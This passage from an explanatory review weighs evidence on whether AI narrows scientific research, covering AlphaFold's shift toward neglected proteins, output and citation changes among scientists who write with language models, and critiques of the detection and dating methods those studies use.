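They compared the groups' centres, which shows where each group is but not how wide a range of topics it covers. Two groups can move apart while each covers as many topics as before. Their search also included papers that discuss or criticise AI without using it. The study is a forerunner to the narrowing claim mainly because it shows that AI papers differ from their neighbours, a difference that could come from their subjects, methods or the works they cite.

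Importing methods from computer science can make individual papers more unusual. According to *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, AI papers are 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers to be in the top 10% for new combinations of existing knowledge, and 5.0 points more likely to introduce new terms. AI papers can still resemble each other as a group. If hundreds of biologists bring the same kind of neural network into biology, each paper will combine ideas in a way that is unusual for the field, but the papers will form a cluster.

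#### Citations and retractions

Castro-Torres and colleagues agree with Hao and colleagues that AI papers attract more citations. In nearly every field, AI works were more likely to receive at least one citation within three years, though energy was an exception. Castro-Torres and colleagues call this advantage unwarranted, but they didn't measure the quality of the works, so the advantage may be partly deserved.

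AI works also had higher retraction rates in every field of the social sciences and humanities and almost every health field. In dentistry, which had one of the smallest gaps, the rate was 0.92 retractions per 1,000 publications for AI works and 0.44 for works with other methods. The pattern was mixed in the life sciences. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI works had the highest rate in only 4 of 17 fields. The rates combine retractions for honest mistakes with those for fraud.

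### Does a narrow group make science narrower?

Even if AI papers do cover fewer subjects, the effect on science as a whole depends on what their authors would otherwise have done. Suppose a discipline publishes 100 papers, five on each of 20 topics. AI then produces 20 papers, ten on each of two topics. These could be additional papers, or they could replace all the work on four of the other topics:

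| | Total papers | Topics covered | Shannon entropy of topics (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 4.32 |
| 20 AI papers added | 120 | 20 | 4.19 |
| 20 AI papers replace work on four topics | 100 | 16 | 3.85 |

The AI papers cover two topics in both cases, so a comparison would find them much narrower than the other papers. But the discipline loses topics only in the second case, where the AI papers displace others. When the AI papers are additional, entropy falls a little because those two topics have a larger share of the total, but there is as much work on the other 18 as before.

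The gap that Hao and colleagues measured between the two groups doesn't distinguish between these cases. Many accounts of the study treat the gap as a loss. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied "overall" by 4.63%. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, writes that the collective range of topics studied shrinks by nearly 5%. Zhao describes the result more accurately, writing that AI papers cover 4.6% less territory than conventional studies.

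AI papers were also too rare to have changed the total by anywhere near 4.63%. They make up 0.75% of the papers in the study, so a random sample of 1,000 papers from all of natural science would contain seven or eight of them. Even if every AI paper had displaced an ordinary paper, the sample's knowledge extent would shrink noticeably only if one of those seven or eight had replaced the farthest paper, and the chance of that is 0.75%.

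The limit is looser today because AI has spread. Castro-Torres and colleagues estimate that in 2024, AI works made up 10.7% of works reporting a method in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences and 3.8% in the health sciences. Duede and colleagues found AI terms in nearly 9% of all papers from 2022. These figures are higher partly because both studies include computer science and count AI papers differently. If AI papers make up a tenth or more of a discipline's papers and mostly replace other work, they could narrow the discipline noticeably.

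Measuring displacement would require following topics or scientists over time, for instance to see whether work on subjects with little data declines as other scientists in the field adopt AI. Hao and colleagues suggest that questions about the origins of natural phenomena are among those most likely to be left behind because data on them are scarce, but they don't report whether the number of papers on such questions has fallen. In the interview with Brown, Evans said AI could crowd out emerging fields.

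A study of a single field offers some evidence against large displacement. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) found that AI users in neuroscience form a separate community, with its own part of the collaboration network and a small set of journals that mostly publish AI research. This community did not really challenge the direction of the discipline. Some of its members came from outside neuroscience, and their papers are probably additional, since they might otherwise not have worked on the brain. Others were already neuroscientists and may well have given up other projects. The separation also fits Duede and colleagues' comparison with oil and water.

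Outside experts have mostly discussed the consequences of the narrowing rather than how Hao and colleagues measured it, and no one appears to have published a formal reply to the *Nature* paper. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, told Zhao that he was amazed by the scale of the analysis and that the variety of AI tools makes such patterns extremely hard to quantify. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist at Yale University, said the results should set off "loud alarm bells" and spoke of a tool that "benefits individuals but destroys science". Her conclusion assumes that AI papers have displaced other work.

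Concern about a narrower range of topics assumes that narrowing is harmful, and Hao and colleagues have some data on that. They divided their papers into 252 subfields and compared each subfield's knowledge extent, or range of topics, with its average citations and its disruption score. A paper has a high disruption score if later authors cite it without also citing the works it builds on. Knowledge extent was almost uncorrelated with both measures (below 0.1 in nearly every case). The team concludes that a subfield can study diverse topics without losing influence or originality, and that diversity probably helps science by giving researchers more options. But the results also mean that narrow subfields had about as much influence and originality as broad ones. The data don't show whether science as a whole would suffer if many subfields became narrower at once.

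AI papers had higher citation counts than other papers but lower disruption scores. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helps develop existing fields more than it helps start new ones. Evans made a similar argument to Brown, saying that if everyone turns to AI, scientists will compete over smaller and smaller performance improvements on the same problems. He added that this describes AI's recent history and that funding agencies and universities could steer AI elsewhere.

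Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University who studies science, told Zhao that the way to do so is to build larger data sets in fields that have made little use of AI, rather than discourage work that relies on data. His proposal would help most if those fields make little use of AI because they lack data. The correlation between data words and AI use is consistent with that explanation, but it would be stronger evidence if the team had excluded AI papers from the count.

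## AlphaFold and research on neglected proteins

Hao and colleagues suspect that AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data, and found a modest correlation between the amount of data and the use of AI. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is a useful contrast because it gave biologists data on millions of proteins that had almost none.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which determines much of what the protein does in a cell. Finding a structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Biologists have published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, but cheap DNA sequencing has given them the amino acid chains of hundreds of millions of proteins. AlphaFold predicts the structure from the chain by comparing related chains from many organisms to infer which amino acids probably end up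 close together.

Every two years, programs compete in a blind contest to predict protein structures. Up to 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its second version averaged nearly 90 in 2020, which the assessors had long treated as equal to experimental accuracy. DeepMind put the first 365,000 predictions online in July 2021, including almost all human proteins. It added 560,000 in December 2021 and had released more than 200 million by July 2022, covering nearly every known protein.

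AlphaFold's predictions added little for "solved" proteins, which already had an experimental structure before the release, but were often the first structural information anyone had about "unsolved" ones. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences to compare the two groups.

### Papers on solved and unsolved proteins

The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, made this comparison for 546,646 proteins in SwissProt, a database that biologists curate by hand. Only 43,855 of them (8%) had a solved structure before July 2021. SwissProt's curators link each protein to papers with strong evidence about it. Hill and Stein counted these papers for 2017 to 2024, excluding those that report structures. The remaining papers cover other basic research, such as what a protein does or how it contributes to a disease.

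Solved proteins had about ten times as many papers each to begin with, so one wouldn't expect both groups to gain the same number. Hill and Stein compared growth rates instead, with a Poisson model:

$$E[Y_{it}] = \exp(\alpha + \lambda U_i + \tau P_t + \kappa U_i P_t)$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the number of papers on protein $i$ in year $t$, $U_i$ is 1 for unsolved proteins and $P_t$ is 1 from 2022 onward. The number of papers on unsolved proteins changes by $e^{\kappa} - 1$ relative to solved ones. Many papers concern several proteins, so Hill and Stein counted them in three ways:

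| Way of counting | Papers per solved protein, 2017–2020 | Papers per unsolved protein, 2017–2020 | $\kappa$ | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every protein gets the whole paper | 4.83 | 0.55 | 0.150 | 16% |
| Proteins share the paper equally | 2.50 | 0.17 | 0.201 | 22% |
| Only papers on a single protein | 1.59 | 0.09 | 0.224 | 25% |

The effect grew over time and reached 35 to 40% in 2024, which explains the range of 15 to 40% in the paper's abstract. Before the release, the two groups grew at similar rates. Research on protein function shifted first, by 16%. Work on gene expression, sequences, disease and interactions between proteins followed from about 2023, with relative rises of 60 to 100% by 2024. Only studies of phenotypes, an organism's observable traits, showed no clear shift.

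If each paper is split equally among the proteins it covers, the estimates imply that unsolved proteins rose from about 45% of the recorded research to about 50%. This change is better evidence about the breadth of a field than the gap between AI papers and other papers, because it includes the work of researchers who didn't use AI as well as those who did. It doesn't show how evenly researchers spread their attention among the unsolved proteins, and a few newly popular ones could account for much of the rise.

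### Experiments and drug development

Biologists have continued to determine protein structures experimentally at almost the same rate since AlphaFold's release, though some people expected it to replace experiments. Hill and Stein examined 61,638 structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive for such work, between 2017 and early 2024. By the end of that period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. Researchers also hardly shifted towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly.

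Predictions and experiments provide partly different information. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which AlphaFold clearly misplaced around 10% of the amino acids whose positions it predicted with very high confidence. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while an experiment can show the shape the protein takes when a drug binds to it.

Many experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method for determining protein structures, researchers usually interpret their measurements using a similar structure, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used this technique about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved structure than for proteins with one. By early 2024 the gap was below ten points, and more than half of the reported starting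 models for proteins without a similar solved structure came from AlphaFold.

Hill and Stein found no comparable shift in early drug development. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, and estimated a relative rise of about 2% for unsolved proteins. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%, so the shift could have been as large as the average one in basic research. The count also misses the many tests that drug companies keep private. If there was no shift, the likely reason is that researchers need more than a protein's structure before they test thousands of molecules. They also need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, and for most neglected proteins they don't.

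### What could bias the comparison

The rise in basic research is only relative, because the number of recorded papers per year fell in both groups after 2021. The drop was about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones when each paper is split equally among the proteins it covers. Much of this is probably because the curators had not yet caught up with recent papers.

That delay could bias the result. Curators reject papers that repeat what SwissProt already contains, as new papers on famous proteins are more likely to do. If curators also process papers on little-known proteins first, the newest years will seem to favour neglected proteins even if research hasn't changed. The bias would be greatest in the least complete year, presumably 2024, when the estimated effect is also greatest. The similar growth before 2021 doesn't rule this out, because curators had already processed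 most of the earlier papers.

Hill and Stein used citations to check whether AlphaFold caused the shift. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely than papers on solved ones to cite one of the three main AlphaFold papers. This supports their explanation, but only about 2% of all the papers cited any of the three. If work on solved proteins was unaffected, a relative rise of 35% means that about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins would not otherwise have been written ($0.35 / 1.35 \approx 0.26$). Either most researchers who benefited from AlphaFold didn't cite it, which Hill and Stein think possible, or something else contributed to the rise.

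AlphaFold also had some effect on the comparison group. An experimental structure often covers only part of a protein, so AlphaFold provided some new information about solved proteins too, which would make the estimate too low. But when a researcher switches from a solved protein to an unsolved one, the count for solved proteins falls as the count for unsolved ones rises. The relative rise is then larger than the actual increase in work on unsolved proteins, although the shift toward them is real.

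The result holds in several other checks. The relative rise falls to between 7 and 17% if a protein also counts as solved when another with at least 30% of the same sequence has a structure. The main analysis leaves out viral proteins, and adding those of the Covid-19 virus makes no noticeable difference.

Hill and Stein also compared 10,280 short unsolved proteins, some of which were too short for AlphaFold's database. Research on the proteins with a prediction rose about 14-fold relative to research on those without one. The confidence interval for 2024 runs from 2-fold to 200-fold, so the comparison supports the direction of the main result but does little to establish its size.

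### Other studies of AlphaFold

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also found a shift towards neglected subjects. They used software to find gene names in papers' titles and abstracts, so delays in curation can't explain their result. Among 248,191 papers that drew on structural knowledge, the share about genes without an experimental structure fell until 2021. By 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the earlier trend. The rise was 5.2 points relative to gene papers that didn't use structures.

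Part of this may be a change in who uses structures. Before AlphaFold, a biologist who studied an unsolved protein had no structure to use, so the paper was less likely to be in the sample. If the same biologist now uses a predicted structure, the paper enters the sample and raises the share of papers about unsolved genes, even though the biologist is still studying the same protein. Hill and Stein avoid this problem by counting papers whether or not they use a structure. The two studies have different weaknesses but find a change in the same direction, which makes a real shift in basic research more likely.

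Studies of experimentally determined structures disagree about whether AlphaFold has shifted research toward neglected proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin grouped 245,396 deposited structures by sequence similarity, and counted a structure as novel if the first one in its group was deposited no more than about a year earlier. Before AlphaFold, the share of novel structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It then stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than the old trend would predict. The change was concentrated in proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts with confidence. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* also describes AlphaFold as helping researchers determine the structures of less-studied proteins.

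Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. For 530,495 proteins, they measured the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with reasonable confidence. They then compared proteins with high and low shares before and after the release. The estimates below are for a protein that AlphaFold predicts confidently from end to end, relative to one for which it predicts nothing confidently:

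| Type of deposited structure | Relative change |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins solved before 2017 | +64% |
| New shapes of proteins already in the archive | +41% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Folds new to the whole archive | −62% |

The number of proteins whose structures were solved for the first time did not rise, and those proteins tended to be similar to ones already solved. According to Mohnen and Gans, AlphaFold makes it easier to study a known protein in more detail but reduces the reward for being the first to solve a new one.

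The 41% rise in all structures is a difference between proteins, so it doesn't contradict the nearly constant total that Hill and Stein found. But Mohnen and Gans do conflict with Sun, Choi and Yin over first structures, and both studies have weaknesses. Sun, Choi and Yin judge novelty against a straight-line trend, but a share that falls by 1.2 points a year has to level off eventually, with or without AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans have few proteins without any confident prediction to use as a comparison. When they pretended that AlphaFold had appeared in 2016, they still found a fall in first structures, so part of that decline began before its actual release.

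Hill and Stein mention that another study, by Qian, found that structural biologists did move away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes. The evidence that the range of subjects has broadened is therefore better for research that uses structures than for the experiments that produce them.

### Why researchers return to the same genes

Researchers had neglected most proteins for decades before AlphaFold's predictions became available. In 2018, Stoeger, Gerlach, Morimoto and Amaral published a study of why scientists ignore potentially important genes. Their model uses a gene's chemical, physical and biological features to predict how much research it should attract. Sun, Choi and Yin used the model to identify 6,981 of 15,056 human genes as potentially understudied in the early 2010s.

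Convenience is part of the explanation. Scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have it too, because experiments on mice are cheaper. Habit may also contribute. Hill and Stein cite estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins but that approved drugs target only about 15% of them. Much of the attention still goes to proteins that scientists knew before they mapped the human genome.

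Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that more data can make this worse. The title refers to a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In their model, people choose among projects of low, medium or high value ($L$, $M$ and $H$), which occur with probabilities $p_L$, $p_M$ and $p_H$. Everyone chooses twice, and the first-round results become public before the second round. Several people can choose the same project without reducing its value.

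Suppose that everyone knows from the start that one project has medium value. Trying an unknown project instead usually means a worse result in the first round, but it might turn up something better for the second. Nobody explores if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

$$M - (p_L L + p_M M + p_H H) > p_H (H - M)$$

For example, suppose a project is worth 0, 4 or 10, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. An unknown project is worth 2.2 on average, so exploring instead of choosing the known project, worth 4, means losing 1.8 in the first round to gain only 0.6 in the second. Everyone therefore chooses the known project twice and earns 8. If five people had five unknown projects instead, they would try one each and share what they learned. Each could expect to earn about 8.35, and the group would have a 41% chance of finding a project worth 10. True and useful information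 about one project leaves everyone slightly worse off, because people who explore take the loss themselves while everyone benefits from what they find.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in which groups chose among five projects. Revealing a medium-value project reduced the groups' earnings by 5% and their likelihood of finding the best outcome by 56%, compared with revealing nothing. Revealing a low-value project had no significant effect, and revealing a high-value one improved the results.

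They then studied research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases between 1980 and 2019, grading each gene-disease link by the strength of its evidence. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, the disease was 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than if all the early genes had looked unpromising. Such a discovery delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years, and the number of new genes under study fell sharply after the discovery. The effect was weaker where there was more competition.

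Early discoveries aren't random, since some diseases may be harder to study. The team therefore used the overlap between human and mouse genes, which influences what scientists study first. The results were similar, but this method assumes that the overlap affects later breakthroughs only through the early discoveries. That is debatable, because mice also make later experiments cheaper.

### Tools that need data and tools that supply it

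AlphaFold and the early genetic discoveries both gave scientists new data, but they seem to have had different effects. One reason is that the early discoveries singled out a few genes, while AlphaFold covered nearly all proteins within about a year. Another is that evidence linking a gene to a disease helps scientists choose which gene to study, whereas a predicted structure makes a protein easier to study but doesn't show that it is more important than another.

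Sun, Choi and Yin propose a more general rule. If $z$ is a project's distance from existing knowledge and $h(z)$ is its perceived chance of success, the benefit of a tool is

$$r(z) = \frac{h_{\text{with tool}}(z)}{h_{\text{without tool}}(z)}$$

If a tool raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% for a familiar protein (a ratio of 1.2) and from 5% to 15% for an obscure one (a ratio of 3), obscure proteins become relatively more attractive, and scientists should move towards them. If the ratio is higher for familiar proteins, scientists should move towards those instead. Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement favoured familiar proteins because it worked only for proteins that resembled a solved one. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, similarly expect the returns to AI tools to differ between fields with plentiful data and fields with little.

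A tool favours well-studied subjects if scientists need existing data on their subject before it is useful. For example, a biologist needs many examples of a disease to train a neural network to recognise it, so this method favours diseases that others have already studied. But biologists can look up a protein in AlphaFold's database even if nobody has determined its structure before, so neglected proteins benefit most.

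DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures of other proteins that experimenters had determined over decades, and later systems will need new structures. Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory gets little of the benefit when its structure of a remote protein improves someone else's AI system, so too few laboratories may take on that work. They suggest rewarding it with grants or prizes.

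## Scientists who write with language models

Unlike AlphaFold, which helps people who study proteins, a large language model (LLM) can help with writing on almost any subject. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several teams have tracked whether scientists change what they read, cite and study when they start using LLMs. Few scientists record when they use an LLM, so the teams infer it from the wording of papers.

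The best-known of these studies is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, which Keigo Kusumegi and five colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. It covers 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The team reports that LLM users post many more papers and cite a more diverse literature, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if AI narrowed attention.

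### Detecting LLM use in an abstract

Kusumegi and colleagues took abstracts written before 2023 and had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite them. This gave them word frequencies for human and LLM prose. Their detector treats a later abstract as a mixture of the two and estimates $\alpha$, the share of its sentences that came from an LLM. If $P(x_i)$ is the probability of sentence $x_i$ in human prose and $Q(x_i)$ its probability in LLM prose, the estimate is the $\alpha$ that maximises

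$$\prod_i \left[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\right]$$

Suppose the detector used only the word "underscore", which appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of LLM sentences. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a large set of abstracts, the best estimate is that an LLM wrote 20% of the sentences, since $0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 11\% = 3\%$. The real detector uses many words, but its estimate for a single abstract is rough because an abstract has few sentences. The main analysis flags an abstract if this estimate, $\alpha$, is above 0.1.

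The detector picks up AI use in a paper's prose but not in its ideas. It misses a biologist who gets a research question from ChatGPT but writes the abstract alone, and it may flag one who only asks for better English. It also can't tell which co-author used the tool. The flag may still be a rough sign that scientists use AI for more than writing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to use it for tasks such as finding information or framing ideas.

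### The gain in output

Kusumegi and colleagues date adoption to an author's first flagged abstract. They compare output before and after that month with the output of authors who never had a flagged abstract, using a stacked difference-in-differences design. Each group of authors who adopted in the same month gets its own comparison group of non-adopters, and the team then combines, or stacks, all these comparisons in one regression. Earlier adopters therefore never serve as the comparison for later ones. The model is

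$$\ln E[y_{it}] = a_i + \delta_{ct} + \sum_{k \neq -1} \gamma_k D^k_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of preprints that author $i$ posts in month $t$, $a_i$ is the author's baseline and $\delta_{ct}$ is a time effect for each month and adoption group. $D^k_{it}$ is 1 for adopters $k$ months after adoption, and $\gamma_k$ gives the change in their output since the month before it, relative to non-adopters.

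Output among scientists who write with LLMs rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. On bioRxiv, their output rose by 89.3%, compared with 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This fits the idea that LLMs mainly make it easier to write in a second language.

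Much of the gain may come from the dating rule. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet worked out the size of this false gain in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*. If an author posts papers at random with an average of $\mu$ a month, and the detector flags each with probability $p$, the month before adoption contains only unflagged papers and so averages $\mu(1-p)$. Later months average $\mu$ again. Output seems to rise by a factor of

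$$\frac{\mu}{\mu(1-p)} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

even if the LLM does nothing. With $p = 0.2$, the false gain is 25%.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and replaced the detector with flags that have nothing to do with LLMs:

| What triggers "adoption" | Average coefficient after adoption | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector (replication) | 0.36 | 43% |
| The word "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 | 45% |
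| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| LLM detector, before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 | 12% |

The journal *PNAS* later published the critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

In their August 2026 reply, Kusumegi and colleagues accept that the artefact is real but argue that it explains only part of the gain. They point out that a meaningless flag can reproduce a real effect, because if LLMs cause a burst of papers, almost any flag will tend to fall within the burst. When they set the random flags to the detector's rate of 14.7%, the detector's estimate was still 0.119 higher, or about 13%.

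They added designs that the dating rule can't bias in the same way. Authors with flagged papers in 2023 posted 17.3% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25.1% more with a stricter detector, but this comparison has no control group. Another design matched new adopters with authors who had the same output that month but no flagged paper yet, and gave a gain of about 7%. This is probably too low, because some of the comparison authors took up LLMs later. All three estimates are below the published gains. In the reply, they defend only the claim that the association exists and is positive, not its size.

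None of the designs removes the problem that authors choose when to start using an LLM. A scientist may turn to one because a large project has just produced several papers to write up. Adopters also differ from other authors. According to *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), the estimated share of AI-generated sentences rose after ChatGPT's release by 6.6 percentage points among first authors in non-English-speaking countries and by 4.6 points among those in English-speaking countries.

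### What adopters cite

For the question of narrowing, the citation results matter more than the output gains. Kusumegi and colleagues linked the preprints to 101.6 million citations and compared each author's references before and after adoption, again relative to non-adopters:

| Change after adoption | All | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to books | +11.9% | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% (not significant) |
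| Median age of references, years | −0.379 | −0.436 | −0.222 | −0.422 |
| Citation impact of references | −2.3% | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% (not significant) |

Adopters did not turn to famous papers, as many people had feared they would. The dating artefact is less likely to distort these results than the results on output, because the typical age of an author's references doesn't automatically change with the number of papers. It is more likely to distort the count of books cited, unless the model holds the number of references constant, because an author who posts more papers cites more of everything.

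The authors describe the pattern as a more diverse knowledge base, but they didn't measure how many different works adopters cite as a group or how evenly their citations are spread. Newer references are also an odd sign of breadth, since Evans treated the same shift as part of a narrowing in 2008. The cited works may have less citation impact simply because they are newer and have had less time to collect citations. References would also look newer if LLMs simply helped scientists post papers sooner, as Amaral argued in 2008 about faster journals.

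The team also examined reading, using 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers. Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, a date the researchers didn't choose. Compared with visitors from Google, visitors from Bing then opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and opened less-cited papers, and the median age of the papers they opened fell by 0.18 years. This could be because some people switched to Bing for particular kinds of search, but the findings agree with the citation results, which makes it more likely that AI search changed what people found.

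LLMs choose references differently when they work without a scientist. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six LLMs write replacements. The LLMs cited popular and older papers more than the human authors had. Scientists who write with LLMs therefore probably either don't accept every reference a model generates from its training data, or use versions that search the web.

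#### Citing across fields

In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni found that papers with more LLM-like text cited a wider range of fields, but that this link weakened over time. They compared papers by the same author in the same field, using about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024. The coefficient for the entropy of cited fields fell from 1.277 in 2021 to 0.455 in 2024. Yan and Ni stress that this decline doesn't mean papers with more LLM-like text had become narrower than others.

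The early figure can't reflect ChatGPT, which didn't exist in 2021. It must come mostly from a style of writing that resembles LLM prose and happens to go with broad citing. If $S$ is the variation in this style, $L$ is new, unrelated variation from actual LLM use, and only style is linked to breadth, the coefficient becomes

$$1.277 \times \frac{\text{Var}(S)}{\text{Var}(S) + \text{Var}(L)}$$

This equals 0.455 if $\text{Var}(L)$ is about 1.8 times $\text{Var}(S)$. So the drop could appear even if LLM use had no effect on citation breadth.

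A smaller study suggests that papers can become narrower in subject while citing more varied literature. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, classified 69,209 papers in health informatics. The LLM-assisted ones covered fewer topics each and lay closer to the centres of those topics, but they cited more references on more varied topics than other recent papers. Feng and colleagues note that a longer, more varied bibliography may include citations that have little to do with the argument.

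### More fields per scientist

Zheng and colleagues looked at the fields in which scientists publish, instead of what they cite. They followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and assigned each of their papers to one of 26 fields. The average entropy of a scientist's papers across fields rose from 0.55 in 2022 to 0.71 in 2025. If the logarithms are natural, as elsewhere in this section, the rise is about as large as a move from three papers in one field and one in another (an entropy of 0.56) to two papers in each (0.69).

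Other measures show the same pattern. The average number of fields per scientist rose from 2.3 to 2.8, 15.6% above the pre-2023 trend. The share of scientists who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%.

Part of the rise in breadth could come from how the team chose its scientists. Everyone in the sample had at least three papers from 2023 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a mainly biomedical archive. They were therefore all active in the years when breadth rose, and active scientists have more chances to publish in several fields. The rise remained after the team controlled for the number of papers. But the rule also favours engineers who had recently moved towards medicine, because they were more likely to have three papers in the archive from those years. Consistent with this, the rise was largest among scientists in engineering and the physical sciences, and more people published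 in both biomedicine and engineering. The pattern also appears in other domains, where this problem should be smaller.

To connect the change with LLMs, Zheng and colleagues compared 244,062 authors whose recent papers had a lot of LLM-like text with 211,911 whose papers had little. They matched the two groups on field, career stage, type of country and output. The first group already worked in more fields before 2023, and the gap then widened. They call this selection plus reinforcement, and say the whole study is descriptive. People who like to explore may have kept exploring with or without an LLM.

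Publishing in more fields also doesn't require knowing more of them. A statistician who analyses data for cardiologists one year and for engineers the next publishes in more fields but may be doing the same job. Scientists' collaborators came from an average of 5.2 fields in 2025, compared with an expected 4.4. In a separate set of 137,120 papers that list each author's roles, the average author had 4.78 roles in 2022 and 4.56 in 2025. Yet heavy users' breadth was less closely related to the breadth of their collaborators, so teamwork is unlikely to explain all of it.

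#### Depth and breadth since 2010

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, found much less change. They sampled 47,959 articles from six broad fields between 2010 and 2025, and reconstructed the earlier work of 1,754 of their authors. Their measure of breadth takes account of how far apart topics are:

$$B = \sum_i \sum_j p_i p_j d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of a paper or of an author's work. The distance $d_{ij}$ is 0 for the same topic, 1/3 for two topics in one subfield, 2/3 for different subfields of one field and 1 for different fields. A paper divided equally among three topics scores 0.44 if the topics are in different subfields of one field, and 0.52 if two share a subfield and the third belongs to another field.

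The breadth of papers fell by 0.0144 between 2010 and 2022, equivalent to about a fifth of papers switching from the second pattern to the first, while the literature they cited stayed about as broad or became slightly broader, and teams grew by 37%. This combination resembles what Feng and colleagues found in LLM-assisted papers, but it was under way long before ChatGPT. Nee and colleagues found no systematic break after 2022, and recent changes in the breadth of papers were no larger in subfields that were already close to AI.

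For individual authors, breadth was 0.033 higher in 2023–2025 than in 2010–2014. The difference shrank to 0.017 and was no longer significant when Nee and colleagues looked only at each author's last ten works, so some of it may reflect authors publishing more. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues less than it may seem to, because Nee and colleagues measured an author's breadth from the five years before the sampled paper. For a 2023 paper, those years are 2018 to 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT. The data can therefore show that scientists were not becoming much broader before LLMs, but they are little evidence of what LLMs have done since.

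### Grant proposals closer to the centre

Grant proposals show what scientists choose to study years before the resulting papers appear. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals to the two main US funders of academic science, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two universities provided about 5,700 confidential proposals from 2021 to 2025, including those that failed, and the researchers added the public summaries of 131,000 awards.

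They estimated LLM use in each abstract with the same kind of detector. They then measured distinctiveness as the average distance between the abstract's embedding $u$ and the embeddings $v_j$ of the $N$ projects that the agency had funded the year before:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1 - \cos(u, v_j)\right)$$

If every embedding has length 1, this equals $1 - u \cdot \bar{v}$, where $\bar{v}$ is the average embedding of the funded projects. It therefore measures how far a proposal lies from the centre of the agency's portfolio, so a near-copy of an unusual grant would still count as distinctive.

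Qian and colleagues ranked each year's abstracts by distinctiveness and compared abstracts by the same investigator. An increase in LLM use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. Higher LLM use was also associated with lower distinctiveness in the confidential proposals.

To test whether LLMs simply make abstracts sound alike, the team had an LLM rewrite abstracts from 2021. The abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed, which is good evidence that wording isn't the whole explanation. Hao and colleagues' comparison of AI papers lacks this check. Investigators may still save LLMs for their safer proposals and write the adventurous ones themselves. The team's comparison can't rule this out, and the team doesn't claim a causal effect.

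| Change from low to high LLM use | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | about −5 percentile points | about −4 percentile points |
| Chance of funding | no significant change | about +4 percentage points |
| Papers from funded projects | no significant change | about +5% |

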